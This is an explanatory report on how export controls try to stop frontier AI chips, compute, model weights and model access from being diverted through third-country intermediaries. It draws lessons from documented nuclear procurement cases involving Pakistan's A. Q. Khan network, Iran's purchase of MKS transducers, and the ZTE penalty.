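# Preventing diversion of frontier AI through third-country commercial partners

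## What is diversion, and which parts of frontier AI can be diverted?

Diversion means moving a controlled item to a user, use or country that the exporting state has not authorised. Many states restrict exports of dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. Examples include certain machine tools and electronic parts. In October 2022 the United States introduced controls on the chips used to train frontier AI, the most capable AI models of the day. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs these controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

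An exporting state can refuse to sell to a country it distrusts, but it has much less control over goods that a buyer in a third country already owns. Most diversion involves such goods.

### The chain of sale

A simple diverted sale has five parties:

maker → distributor → foreign buyer → freight forwarder → hidden end user

A manufacturer sells AI servers to a distributor, which sells them to a company in a third country. That company hires a freight forwarder to arrange shipping to an end user whose name appears nowhere in the paperwork. The buyer may be a front company, which exists to hide the real customer, or a working business with real offices that has agreed to buy on someone else's behalf.

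The false statement usually comes from the foreign buyer, which declares that it will use the servers itself. The distributor passes this on to the maker, and the exporter copies it into its filing with the US government, and neither has to lie to do so. BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance allows sellers to rely on what a customer tells them and repeat it in official documents, unless something about the deal looks wrong. The documents for a diverted shipment can therefore be entirely consistent with one another, because they all repeat the buyer's statement.

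Sometimes the distributor knowingly takes part in the scheme. In other cases, the buyer is honest at the time of sale but resells the servers a year later. Questioning the buyer before the sale would not have uncovered the plan, because it did not yet exist.

### How US law follows an item abroad

The EAR still apply after an item crosses the first border, which is necessary to control this chain. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, covers all US-origin items "wherever located". Sending such an item from one foreign country to another is a re-export, which can need a US licence just as the original export did. A change of end user or end use inside a single foreign country is also covered, as an in-country transfer. If goods pass through a harmless country on the way, the EAR still treat the shipment as an export to its final destination.

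Foreign-made goods can also fall under US rules. A foreign product generally comes under the EAR if controlled US parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to one of a few embargoed states such as Iran. The foreign direct product rule also covers certain goods with no US parts, if they are made directly from specified US technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment is itself a product of that technology. This rule matters a great deal for AI chips, most of which are made in Taiwan.

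Falling under the EAR does not by itself mean that a sale needs a licence. That depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Two lists do much of the work:

- Country Group D:5 is the list of countries under a US arms embargo, including Iran, Russia and China. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), China here includes Hong Kong. The chip rules name Macau separately and treat it the same way.
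- The Entity List names particular foreign parties to whom sellers may not send controlled items without a licence. A listed company triggers the requirement whether it appears as purchaser, as end user or as a consignee somewhere in between.

For advanced chips, licensing also depends on ownership. A company in Singapore whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters in Beijing needs a licence as if it were in China. This rule blocks the simplest form of evasion, buying through a new foreign subsidiary, but it doesn't cover a buyer with no ownership link to the real customer. The Entity List has a similar weakness because it identifies companies by name, and a newly created company isn't on it. BIS tries to compensate by telling sellers to be suspicious of a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a listed firm, especially if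 it wants to buy what the listed firm used to buy.

### What the seller has to know

Many of these rules apply only if the seller has "knowledge" that the goods are heading somewhere forbidden. In the EAR, the word has a broader meaning than in everyday speech and includes awareness that this is highly probable, which investigators can infer from a person's conscious disregard or deliberate avoidance of facts. A post on the New York University law blog Compliance Enforcement calls such awareness an equal alternative to actual knowledge. BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed a lower threshold, "more likely than not", and a test of what a reasonable person would have known, but the older wording is still in force.

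A seller acquires knowledge mainly through red flags, warning signs that oblige it to inquire before proceeding with the sale. BIS publishes a list of them, with examples such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a customer declining the installation that normally comes with a machine or offering cash for something very expensive, and paperwork that names a freight forwarder as the final destination. Uncertainty about who will finally own or use the goods is also a red flag, and BIS singles out advanced computing items as a case where the seller would normally know this.

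Once a red flag appears, the seller has to ask questions and then reconsider the deal. The sale can proceed if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise, the seller should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, because continuing risks a later finding that it had "knowledge". A company cannot protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask, which BIS calls self-blinding and usually treats as an aggravating factor. One employee's knowledge can also count as the firm's.

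An exporter has no duty to check what a customer says unless there is a red flag or a specific rule applies. The standard therefore catches careless diverters and wilfully ignorant sellers, but it may miss a buyer who places a plausible order, pays on normal terms and accepts installation.

### Which chips count as advanced

US rules sort chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of raw computing power. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

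$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the larger of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of theirs.

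The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. The multiplication adjusts for the fact that chips generally run faster on shorter numbers. A chip reaches the threshold with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If its TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. A chip advertised at 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits would have a TPP of 16,000, more than three times the threshold.

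A maker could try to stay below 4,800 by selling smaller chips for the customer to combine. A second test therefore covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres, so a chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 is covered if that area is about 270 square millimetres or less. A further category covers some less dense data-centre chips.

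TPP is a property of the chip alone, so an official cannot use it to determine how many chips a customer has or who is using them. Both become important when computing power is rented out.

### Why the United States restricts these chips, and the case against

BIS (2023) gave the official reasons in a rule that tightened the original controls. BIS said that models trained on advanced chips can help design and use weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants such models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds cyber-espionage and disinformation to the list.

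China rejects this account. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, called the latest restrictions "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and disrupting the chip trade, and threatened countermeasures, as Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Whatever one thinks of the policy, "long-arm jurisdiction" is a fair description of the law, because the EAR claim authority over a sale between two foreign companies on foreign soil. Without that authority, the EAR could not affect later sales in the supply chain.

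Companies object on other grounds. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, argued that selling chips in China would keep the country dependent on American technology, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). One commenter on the 2022 controls warned BIS that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. Another expected smaller firms to give up lawful trade because they could not follow the rules. BIS denied that only a handful of experts could understand the rules, though it simplified some provisions. It conceded more on lost sales, saying that it shared the concern about controls that the United States imposes alone.

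The argument about substitutes is partly a forecast. Buyers who go to great trouble to get smuggled American chips evidently do not consider the local alternative good enough yet, but their behavior does not show what Chinese makers will offer in five years.

After BIS named Singapore among five countries with an "unacceptable risk of diversion", a government spokesperson said that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with it to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). This is not a promise to enforce American law, which matters when US officials want to inspect a warehouse there.

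### Three safeguards

Governments and sellers rely on three main defences against diversion. One is the end-use check, a government visit either before a licence is granted, to confirm that the buyer is real, or after delivery, to confirm that the goods are where they should be. US law authorises BIS to do both kinds of check abroad, but requires its officials to follow the host country's laws as far as possible.

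Licence conditions are duties attached to permission to export, such as reporting, inspection or a ban on resale. For instance, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows certain chip sales to China only if the recipient screens its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. But if the chips go to a country for which no licence is required, the exporting state has no licence to attach conditions to.

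The remaining defence is to vet intermediaries, meaning the distributors, resellers, brokers, forwarders and data-centre operators between maker and end user. The seller runs know-your-customer checks on who a company is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. Vetting can stop a sale before anything has moved, but it depends heavily on what the buyer chooses to disclose.

### Four things to divert

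All of this developed around physical goods, but obtaining chips is only one way for a barred user to get frontier AI. The user can also rent time on chips in another country's data centre, which is called remote access. It can obtain a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and run the model on its own computers. Or it can use the model over the internet through an account that someone else opened.

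Chips fit the legal idea of diversion best, because an export is essentially a shipment or transmission. When a Chinese company rents computing power in Malaysia, the chips stay in Malaysia and only data and results cross the border. BIS (2026) describes its November 2026 rule as a way to stop such arrangements from getting around the limits on physical shipments.

Weights are software, and the EAR do not cover published software, so diversion is a concern only for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. BIS first imposed controls on some closed-model weights in January 2025, in a rule that it never enforced and has since rescinded. Guidance from that period warned cloud providers of a "substantial risk" that weights trained on their machines would end up abroad without a licence, because of the weights' "digital nature".

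The four differ in what a seller or an inspector can do about them after delivery:

| | Count it? | Copy it? | Inspect it? | Cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, unit by unit | No, short of building a chip factory | Yes, if the owner and host state allow a visit | Not usually; the seller can refuse service and further orders |
| Rented computing power | Yes, from the operator's usage records | No, but the customer keeps whatever it computed | Partly; a visit shows the machines but not who is behind an account | Yes, at once |
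| Model weights | No; one file can become any number of files | Yes, perfectly and at almost no cost | Barely; a visit cannot rule out a copy elsewhere | No, once a copy is out |
| Access to a model | Yes, by account and by request | The model stays put, but users can save its answers | Partly; the provider sees requests but may not see a reseller's customers | Yes, account by account |

An inspector who finds 90 servers where there should be 100 knows that ten are missing. Finding a file of model weights in place is almost no evidence against diversion, because copying the file would have left the original there. End-use checks are therefore much less useful for weights, and prevention depends more on choosing the host carefully and securing its systems before the file arrives.

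Unlike a buyer of chips, a customer who rents computing in a data centre cannot take the hardware away, and the operator can end the customer's access in seconds, which a chip seller ordinarily cannot do. But the operator must first realise that the customer is not who it claims to be, and to do so it relies on the same kind of statement that the foreign buyer makes about the servers.

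## How did Pakistan's nuclear programme buy through third countries?

Decades before anyone smuggled AI servers, Pakistan's nuclear programme relied on foreign buyers who misstated where goods were going. The programme mainly sought equipment to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. An enrichment plant links hundreds or thousands of centrifuges together, and the same plant can produce reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how its operators connect them. Many of the parts are therefore dual-use.

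### Buying parts instead of machines

A. Q. Khan, the engineer who later ran Pakistan's enrichment programme, learned enrichment technology while working in the Netherlands for Urenco, a European enrichment consortium. His employer asked him to translate German centrifuge designs into Dutch, which gave him 16 days of unsupervised access to them, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005). In August 1975 Pakistan began buying parts from Urenco's suppliers. S. A. Butt, a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for high-frequency inverters, which control centrifuge motors. Many later orders went to Dutch firms that Khan already knew.

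*Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick 2007) summarises a study of the network that Fitzpatrick edited for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). Pakistan's agents often paid up to 50 per cent above the market price, and its embassies sent material home in diplomatic bags. When governments tightened their controls in the late 1970s, Pakistan bought individual components instead of complete units. It also looked for "pre-forms", unfinished pieces that the controls did not necessarily cover, and built factories to make as many parts as it could itself.

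Each of these changes moved the purchase one stage earlier in the manufacturing process. The buyer had more work to do, but the seller often didn't need a licence. Peter Griffin, a British businessman who supplied Khan for 25 years, boasted that his shipments met whatever export controls were in force at the time. The same may well be true of much of the trade. Fitzpatrick warned that deals described as "black market" were often of unclear legality.

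The network falsified the end user for items that remained controlled. Fitzpatrick cited court documents on two members in South Africa who altered an innocent local company's old order forms to obtain German flow meters for Pakistan's enrichment plants. The meters went to South Africa and then to Dubai to be shipped onward. Senior Pakistani nuclear officials have admitted buying through offshore companies under civilian cover, according to exportcontrols.info.

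### From buying to selling

During the 1980s Pakistan moved to a more advanced centrifuge, which left Khan with surplus older machines and suppliers who knew how to make more. The IISS study, quoted by the Independent Institute, also found that Khan's European partners earned much more from foreign customers than they had from Pakistan.

Dubai became the hub. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman there, met Khan while selling air conditioners to his laboratory and became his main organiser. Tahir later told Malaysian investigators that in 1994 or 1995 he had forwarded two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran, on an Iranian company's ship. He said that the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, carried in two briefcases. This is his account, recorded in the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), and no court has tested it. (Iran also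 ran purchasing networks of its own.)

Less is publicly known about Khan's dealings with North Korea. Experts interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation* said that North Korea received Khan's centrifuge blueprints in exchange for ballistic missile technology. Accounts differ on how far Pakistan's government approved Khan's deals. Albright and Rietz argue in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that Khan sold to Libya and Iran without state authority, and that he went beyond what the state had sanctioned with North Korea. Khan confessed in 2004 but later said he had only followed orders.

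Libya is the best-documented customer because it gave up its programme in December 2003 and opened its sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) dates the first dealings to January 1984, when Khan offered centrifuge technology and a Libyan official judged the technology too demanding for the country. Libya and Khan had a deal by 1991, but a UN embargo interrupted it in 1992, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists told the IAEA that they had seen and received some of this equipment.

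Libya returned to Khan's network in 1995. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges of the older type and parts for another 200, and in September 2000 it received two of the newer type. It ordered 5,000 of the newer machines and later raised the order to 10,000. The network could not supply so many from surplus stock, so it acted as a general contractor and arranged production and shipping through companies in several countries. The IAEA lists 13 countries, including Japan, South Korea, Spain and Liechtenstein.

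### The factory in Malaysia

One of the manufacturers was Scomi Precision Engineering, or Scope, a Malaysian firm that made parts for cars and the oil industry and had about 30 permanent staff. In 2001 Tahir offered it what he called a legitimate contract for oil and gas components. He also sent a consultant, the Swiss engineer Urs Tinner, who set up the machines and recommended buying about 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German metal supplier.

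According to the Royal Malaysia Police, Scope made 14 types of component for about 13 million ringgit (roughly $3.4 million) and sent them to Aryash Trading Company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The police also found a delivery note from August 2002 addressed to another Dubai firm, Gulf Technical Industries. On Tinner's instructions, those goods went instead to Desert Electrical Equipment Factory, which Swiss prosecutors later described as a workshop set up to train technicians. The police found no document showing that Scope had shipped anything to Libya.

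The *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, was carrying Scope's parts from Dubai to Libya when the authorities searched it at the Italian port of Taranto in early October 2003. (Malaysian police give the date as 4 October, while the Swiss court that later tried Tinner gives it as 3 October.) They removed five containers, whose contents included 2,208 centrifuge casings in wooden boxes with Scope's logo. Part of the cargo stayed on board and reached Libya, according to the Swiss judgment, the Bundesstrafgericht's *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (2012). Tahir said that another consignment, of Turkish electrical equipment, also got through via Dubai two weeks later.

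Malaysian nuclear regulators studied photographs of the seized parts and could not confirm that they belonged to a centrifuge. They said such parts could fit many industrial machines, and that identifying them would require seeing much more of the assembly. Horst Pütter, a Urenco employee who advised German prosecutors, saw components recovered from Libya and plans seized in South Africa for a plant of 5,832 centrifuges. He ruled out any purpose except producing highly enriched uranium for weapons. The Swiss judges did not give his opinion the full weight of expert evidence, because the file did not show that anyone had formally instructed him as an expert. Still, the difference between the two assessments suggests that an inspector at Scope's factory could have learned little from the goods alone.

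The police concluded that Scope had broken no law, since Malaysia's nuclear licensing act did not cover such parts. They also said the aluminium was uncontrolled, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* notes that some of the goods in this supply chain were on international dual-use lists. The police statement reads partly as a defence of Malaysia and puts most of the responsibility on Europeans, so its findings about a Malaysian company deserve some caution.

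### What the intermediaries knew

Urs Tinner worked with his father Friedrich and his brother Marco, who supplied the network from Switzerland. Their accounts of what they knew, and those of the other intermediaries, differ a good deal:

| Intermediary | Role | What they knew or claimed to know | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope's managers | Made the parts | Believed that they were for oil and gas; the police accepted this | No prosecution |
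| B. S. A. Tahir | Placed the order and shipped the parts on | Knew that Libya was the customer; said that Khan's contractors, including the Tinners, knew too | Four years' detention in Malaysia without charge |
| Urs Tinner | Ran production at Scope | Said that he gradually recognised centrifuge parts, assumed they were for Pakistan, and heard about Libya from Tahir shortly before the seizure | Convicted |
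| Friedrich Tinner | Supplied valves and trained technicians | Admitted that Pakistan's 1998 bomb test disproved Khan's assurances of peaceful use, but said that he became suspicious only around 2002 | Convicted |
| Marco Tinner | Handled orders and paperwork | Said that he had end-user certificates for early orders, and could assume by 1999 or 2000 that the goods were for nuclear technology | Convicted |
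| Peter Griffin | Planned a Libyan machine workshop, according to Tahir | Said that his shipments always met the export rules | No prosecution |

Tahir had a reason to spread the blame, while the Tinners stood to gain by playing down what they knew. Documents support Tahir's account on at least one point. Minutes of an October 1998 meeting between Khan, Tahir, and Friedrich and Urs Tinner mention buying equipment to make parts for 2,000 "machines" a year, and Friedrich conceded that these were probably centrifuges. The Swiss Federal Criminal Court found it beyond question that the Tinners had acted intentionally.

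The family accepted an indictment stating that they had taken the risk of supporting a nuclear weapons programme for an unknown recipient, and the judges noted that none of them had confessed to working for Libya. This is a narrower admission than the one described by Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial and write that the family pleaded guilty to knowingly helping Libya.

Scope is the harder case. Urs Tinner took back each drawing once a part was finished and wiped the design files from the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff accepted this. The order was a single large one for a trading company, with no named end user. Under current US guidance, the missing name would be a red flag, and a seller in Scope's position would have to ask Tahir who wanted the parts, but Tahir could have invented an answer.

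### The copied designs

Urs Tinner also digitised centrifuge drawings for Khan, and one set of the files went to the Libyans, according to Tahir's testimony. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reported that Swiss investigators found more sensitive files on the family's encrypted computers, including nuclear weapon designs that were smaller and more advanced than the one Libya had bought. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation's *Fall Tinner* (2009), states that the Tinners received weapon plans through Khan's network. Khan denied any connection with the plans, according to Swissinfo's *Pakistani nuclear expert denies supplying plans*.

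In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered the destruction, under IAEA supervision, of everything investigators had seized. Albright and Rietz put the total at about 900,000 files on more than 80 drives. But in December 2008 the prosecutor found a copy of the police's final report in the archive, with 39 binders of attachments. The surviving papers included 58 pages on making nuclear weapons, which the justice ministry later destroyed, as Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reported. Investigators had also shared evidence with other governments, which the order did not bind.

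Switzerland held the drives and had full authority over its own archives, but it still missed a set of copies. Nobody had comparable control over files outside the country. A senior IAEA official told Albright that other people were bound to have received the designs, and asked how the authorities could recover them without knowing who had them. Albright raised the possibility that Iran or North Korea had bought them. The IAEA established that members of the network held substantial information on making weapons, much of it electronic. The Italian authorities could count 2,208 casings, but no equivalent count exists for copies of the designs, and the same difficulty arises with model weights.

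### Spark gaps through South Africa

Pakistani purchasing continued after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's network. In a separate case already under way by then, Humayun Khan, a different man who ran a business in Islamabad, asked Asher Karni, an electronics dealer in Cape Town, in 2003 to find triggered spark gaps. These small switches emit precisely timed electrical pulses. Hospitals use them in machines that break up kidney stones, but they can also detonate a nuclear weapon, as Mother Jones' *The Middleman* (2005) explains. US rules allowed their export to South Africa but required a licence for Pakistan.

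Karni first approached the French sales representative of the maker, PerkinElmer. The representative told him that he needed a US export licence and would have to certify that the devices would stay in South Africa and not be used for any nuclear purpose. Karni told Khan this and at first declined to pursue the order. Khan persuaded him to keep looking, and Karni turned to a broker in New Jersey for 200 of the devices. This account comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators and other commodities* (2005).

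The representative's questions would probably not have stopped the sale, since Karni found another way to buy. In July 2003 an anonymous source told US agents about the order, and PerkinElmer agreed to disable the devices before shipping them. Agents then tracked the first 66 to Cape Town and on through the United Arab Emirates to Pakistan. Karni pleaded guilty to five felonies in September 2004, including illegal exports of oscilloscopes, and received 36 months in prison. The sentencing guideline range was 87 to 108 months, but the judge gave him credit for his cooperation.

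Karni admitted his own part when he pleaded guilty, but Humayun Khan has only been indicted, in April 2005. Dawn reported that a Pakistani embassy official denied Khan had procured the switches. Khan was the authorised distributor in Pakistan for Tektronix, the American company that made the oscilloscopes. Manufacturers tend to trust established partners like him, which matters for vetting intermediaries.

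### Thirty-eight exports, 29 suppliers

In January 2020 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of five men linked to Business World, a front company in Rawalpindi. The prosecutors allege that between September 2014 and October 2019 the men bought American goods for the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission and the Advanced Engineering Research Organization, both on the US Entity List. The commission had been listed since 1998. The research organization was added in 2014 after US officials found that it had used front companies to buy goods for missile and drone programmes.

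The U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Men Indicted for Operating an International Procurement Network* says the indictment lists 38 exports from 29 American companies, an average of about 1.3 per company. Front companies posed as the buyers and end users and appeared to be making the payments, and the suppliers repeated the false names in their export filings. Prosecutors do not accuse any supplier of complicity. With so few sales, a typical supplier would have had little chance to notice a pattern. None of the five men was in custody when the case became public, and the charges remain allegations.

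Other cases have ended in convictions. Two defendants in Connecticut pleaded guilty in 2018 in a case over exports to Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission and two other listed bodies. Manufacturers delivered the goods to a U.S. address, and the defendants sent them on to Pakistan, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Connecticut Business Owners Who Profited from Unlawful Exports to Pakistan Are Sentenced*. Separately, an American executive received a year in prison for supplying computer equipment to the Commission from 2006 to 2015, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Executive Gets Prison Sentence for Illegal Exports*.

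Researchers at Project Alpha, a King's College London group that studies illicit trade, also found layers of middlemen and front companies, and thought some suppliers might not know whom they were serving. They judged purchases from China to be so large that the Chinese state must be either complicit or negligent in controlling its own firms (King's College London, *Research opens a window into Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme*, 2016). If so, stricter American vetting would not affect a large part of Pakistan's supply.

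### What the controls achieved

It is hard to say how much the controls delayed Pakistan, because nobody knows how long an unrestricted programme would have taken. Foreign governments knew about the purchases by the late 1970s, and the United States cut off economic and military aid in April 1979. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recounts Khan's later claim that his plant was producing weapon-grade uranium by 1982, which is about seven years after the first orders.

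The evidence of delay is better for Libya. The embargo of 1992 stranded its first order, and the IAEA found that Libya never received the rotating parts for the 10,000 machines it ordered later. Libya also had trouble with the centrifuges it could get, which explains some of the delay. But the Swiss judges credited the seizure of the *BBC China* with prompting Libya's decision to give up the programme.

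Controls raised costs, but high prices also attracted suppliers. The Tinners received 22.5 million Swiss francs from Tahir, according to evidence the judges presented at trial. Fitzpatrick argued that controls work by raising costs and risks until most suppliers lose interest. The risks for Khan's suppliers were modest, and by 2007 only a few of about 40 publicly identified associates were in prison. The Swiss court sentenced Urs Tinner to 50 months and Marco to 41, and gave their father a suspended sentence. All three walked free because the sons had already served their time in custody (DW, 2012).

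Intelligence probably did more than licensing to break up the network, but collecting it meant letting Khan continue. American officials twice persuaded the Dutch authorities not to arrest him so that they could keep watching him, and he later supplied three more countries. In June 2003 the Tinners signed a $1 million contract with a CIA front company. Albright and Rietz credit the family with helping to bring down the network, but the judges thought the Tinners had acted mainly for money and out of fear.

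Export controls also changed the routes that buyers used. *Trick of the Trade* (2020), a study of trade data by the Washington research organisation C4ADS, identified 46 companies at high risk of buying illicitly for Pakistan's nuclear programme. It found that Pakistani buyers, who face strict controls, were more likely than Indian buyers to use transshipment hubs.

The main legal response was UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, which for the first time required every state to have export controls. This addressed the gap Malaysian police had described two months earlier, but the resolution set no common standard for what the controls should cover. Three years later, Fitzpatrick found that many countries still had no such laws, more had yet to implement them, and only a handful backed them with thorough investigations and strict penalties.

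## How do Iranian buyers obtain controlled parts?

Khan's network sold Iran its early centrifuges, but an enrichment plant needs instruments and spare parts for as long as it runs. Iran also wants foreign electronics for its drones and missiles. US sanctions ban nearly all direct sales, so Iranian buyers go through traders in places such as Dubai, Turkey and China. In one of the best-documented cases, the parts left the United States under government licences.

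### The MKS transducers

MKS Instruments, a company in Andover, Massachusetts, makes pressure transducers, which convert the pressure of a gas into an electrical signal. Uranium enrichment centrifuges spin in a vacuum, and their operators have to monitor the pressure in the machines and the pipes between them. The transducers must measure very low pressures and withstand uranium gas, which is highly corrosive. Few companies make suitable transducers, and the devices wear out. A US exporter needs a licence to send them to China and cannot send them to Iran at all.

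*Illicit Trade Networks* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs one scheme from court evidence, including emails and chat logs. Albright was also an expert witness for the prosecution. In February 2009 Eyvaz Technic, a Tehran company that supplied Iran's centrifuge programme, asked an Iranian trader named Seyed Jamili for 790 transducers, which it could no longer buy directly in England. Jamili turned to Sihai Cheng, a Chinese businessman who had worked with him since 2005.

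Cheng first approached MKS's subsidiary in Shanghai and said his customer was in Singapore. The staff asked who the customer was and refused to deal with him when he wouldn't tell them. He then found a middleman, Wang Ping, who also asked about the end user but relented when Cheng offered a large order.

Wang already had partners inside the subsidiary. Its sales manager, Qiang Hu, and several colleagues had been supplying unapproved customers since 2007. The sales to Cheng went roughly as follows:

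1. The Shanghai staff sent headquarters an order in the name of a genuine Chinese customer or of a front company that Wang owned.
2. Headquarters believed them. It shipped the goods under the customer's existing licence or applied to the Commerce Department for a new one.
3. When the transducers reached Shanghai, the staff handed them to Wang instead of the named customer.
4. Cheng removed the serial numbers and sent the transducers through Hong Kong to Tehran.

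One of Wang's companies supposedly wanted the transducers for medical cleaning equipment. Investigators alleged that it received $4.5 million worth of goods, according to Export Law Blog's *PRC Citizen Arrested For Manometer Exports* (2012). The Shanghai staff kept two sets of books and showed the false set to auditors from headquarters.

Cheng supplied 1,185 transducers in eleven shipments between April 2009 and early 2011. Albright and colleagues estimated that each cascade, a group of linked centrifuges, needed about 20: one for each of 15 enrichment stages and five elsewhere. Iran had installed 58 cascades by early 2012, which gives

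$$58 \times 20 = 1{,}160$$

Cheng's deliveries alone could therefore have equipped every cascade. This estimate is rough because it relies partly on photographs of a pilot plant, and the production plants may have used fewer transducers. The photographs date from 2008, before Cheng's first shipment, so Iran must have had another source of MKS transducers. The Taipei Times (2010) reported that Iran also obtained Swiss-made pressure gauges through third countries.

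US authorities arrested Hu in May 2012 while he was visiting Massachusetts, and he later received 34 months in prison. British police arrested Cheng in 2014, when he came for a football match. He pleaded guilty to six counts in December 2015 and admitted causing the export of 185 transducers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Guilty of Supplying Iran with Goods*. The figure of 1,185 comes from the evidence at his sentencing. Judge Patti Saris found that he had "knowingly provided material support to develop a nuclear weapon" and sentenced him to nine years, according to the department's *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years*. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Jamili in January 2016 as part of a prisoner deal with Iran, so no court has tested them.

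### Why a valid licence gave no protection

An export licence reflects the government's judgement of a named customer. Hu's group used the name of a genuine customer that had no part in the sale, so BIS could have investigated that company thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

MKS headquarters was in a weak position too, because it depended on the Shanghai office for information about customers and for records of what they had received, and the same people falsified both. Albright and colleagues note that shipments to Shanghai rose unusually fast, but the office could just as well have been good at selling. Headquarters might have learned more by asking the genuine customers directly how many transducers they had received. This wouldn't have worked with Wang's companies, because Wang would have answered. Prosecutors did not target MKS, which cooperated with them.

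The scheme also served less sinister buyers. Export Law Blog notes that, with one doubtful exception, investigators did not claim that Hu's customers would have been refused their own licences. His emails suggested that some Chinese firms wanted so few transducers that applying wasn't worth the trouble. If so, Cheng paid to use an existing channel for avoiding paperwork, and Iran didn't have to corrupt anyone at MKS.

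### Mayrow in Dubai

The transducers were specialised enough for the government to license them individually, but Mayrow General Trading, an electronics dealer in Dubai, allegedly bought much more ordinary parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) said it had reason to believe that Mayrow and related firms had acquired components suitable for the kind of roadside bombs that insurgents were using against coalition forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. Iran Watch's *Mayrow General Trading* notes that, according to the US Justice Department, the network also conspired to send American goods to Iran.

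BIS restricted sales to particular customers because requiring a licence for every cheap electronic part sold worldwide would be unworkable. From June 2006, sellers needed a licence to supply Mayrow or seven related parties with any item subject to the EAR. Three months later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Amendment to General Order No. 3* (2006) added more names, including a German company and a second Dubai firm, Mayrow Technics. BIS put Mayrow on the Entity List in September 2008.

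BIS needed only "reason to believe" to do this, which let it act long before a criminal case could have finished.

### ZTE: punishing a company that needs American parts

ZTE is a large Chinese manufacturer of telecoms equipment with a reputation to protect. It won contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars to build and run networks in Iran, and re-exported American equipment there without licences. In 2011 its legal department drafted a memorandum on evading US controls, and the chief executive approved it. In early 2016, while US officials were investigating, ZTE set up a team to destroy or hide records of its more recent Iranian business. It also misled its outside lawyers.

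In March 2017 ZTE admitted 380 violations and agreed to pay $1.19 billion, then a record for an export-control case, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017). BIS suspended both $300 million of the penalty and a seven-year ban on receiving American goods, on condition that ZTE followed the rules and told the truth.

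ZTE then broke the settlement by lying about staff discipline. It had told US officials that it had punished, or would punish, 39 employees involved in the violations. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for details in February 2018, ZTE had not yet issued the promised letters of reprimand, and all but one of those employees had received their 2016 bonuses, according to the BIS *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*. Some news reports attributed the resulting ban to new shipments to Iran, but BIS did not base it on any.

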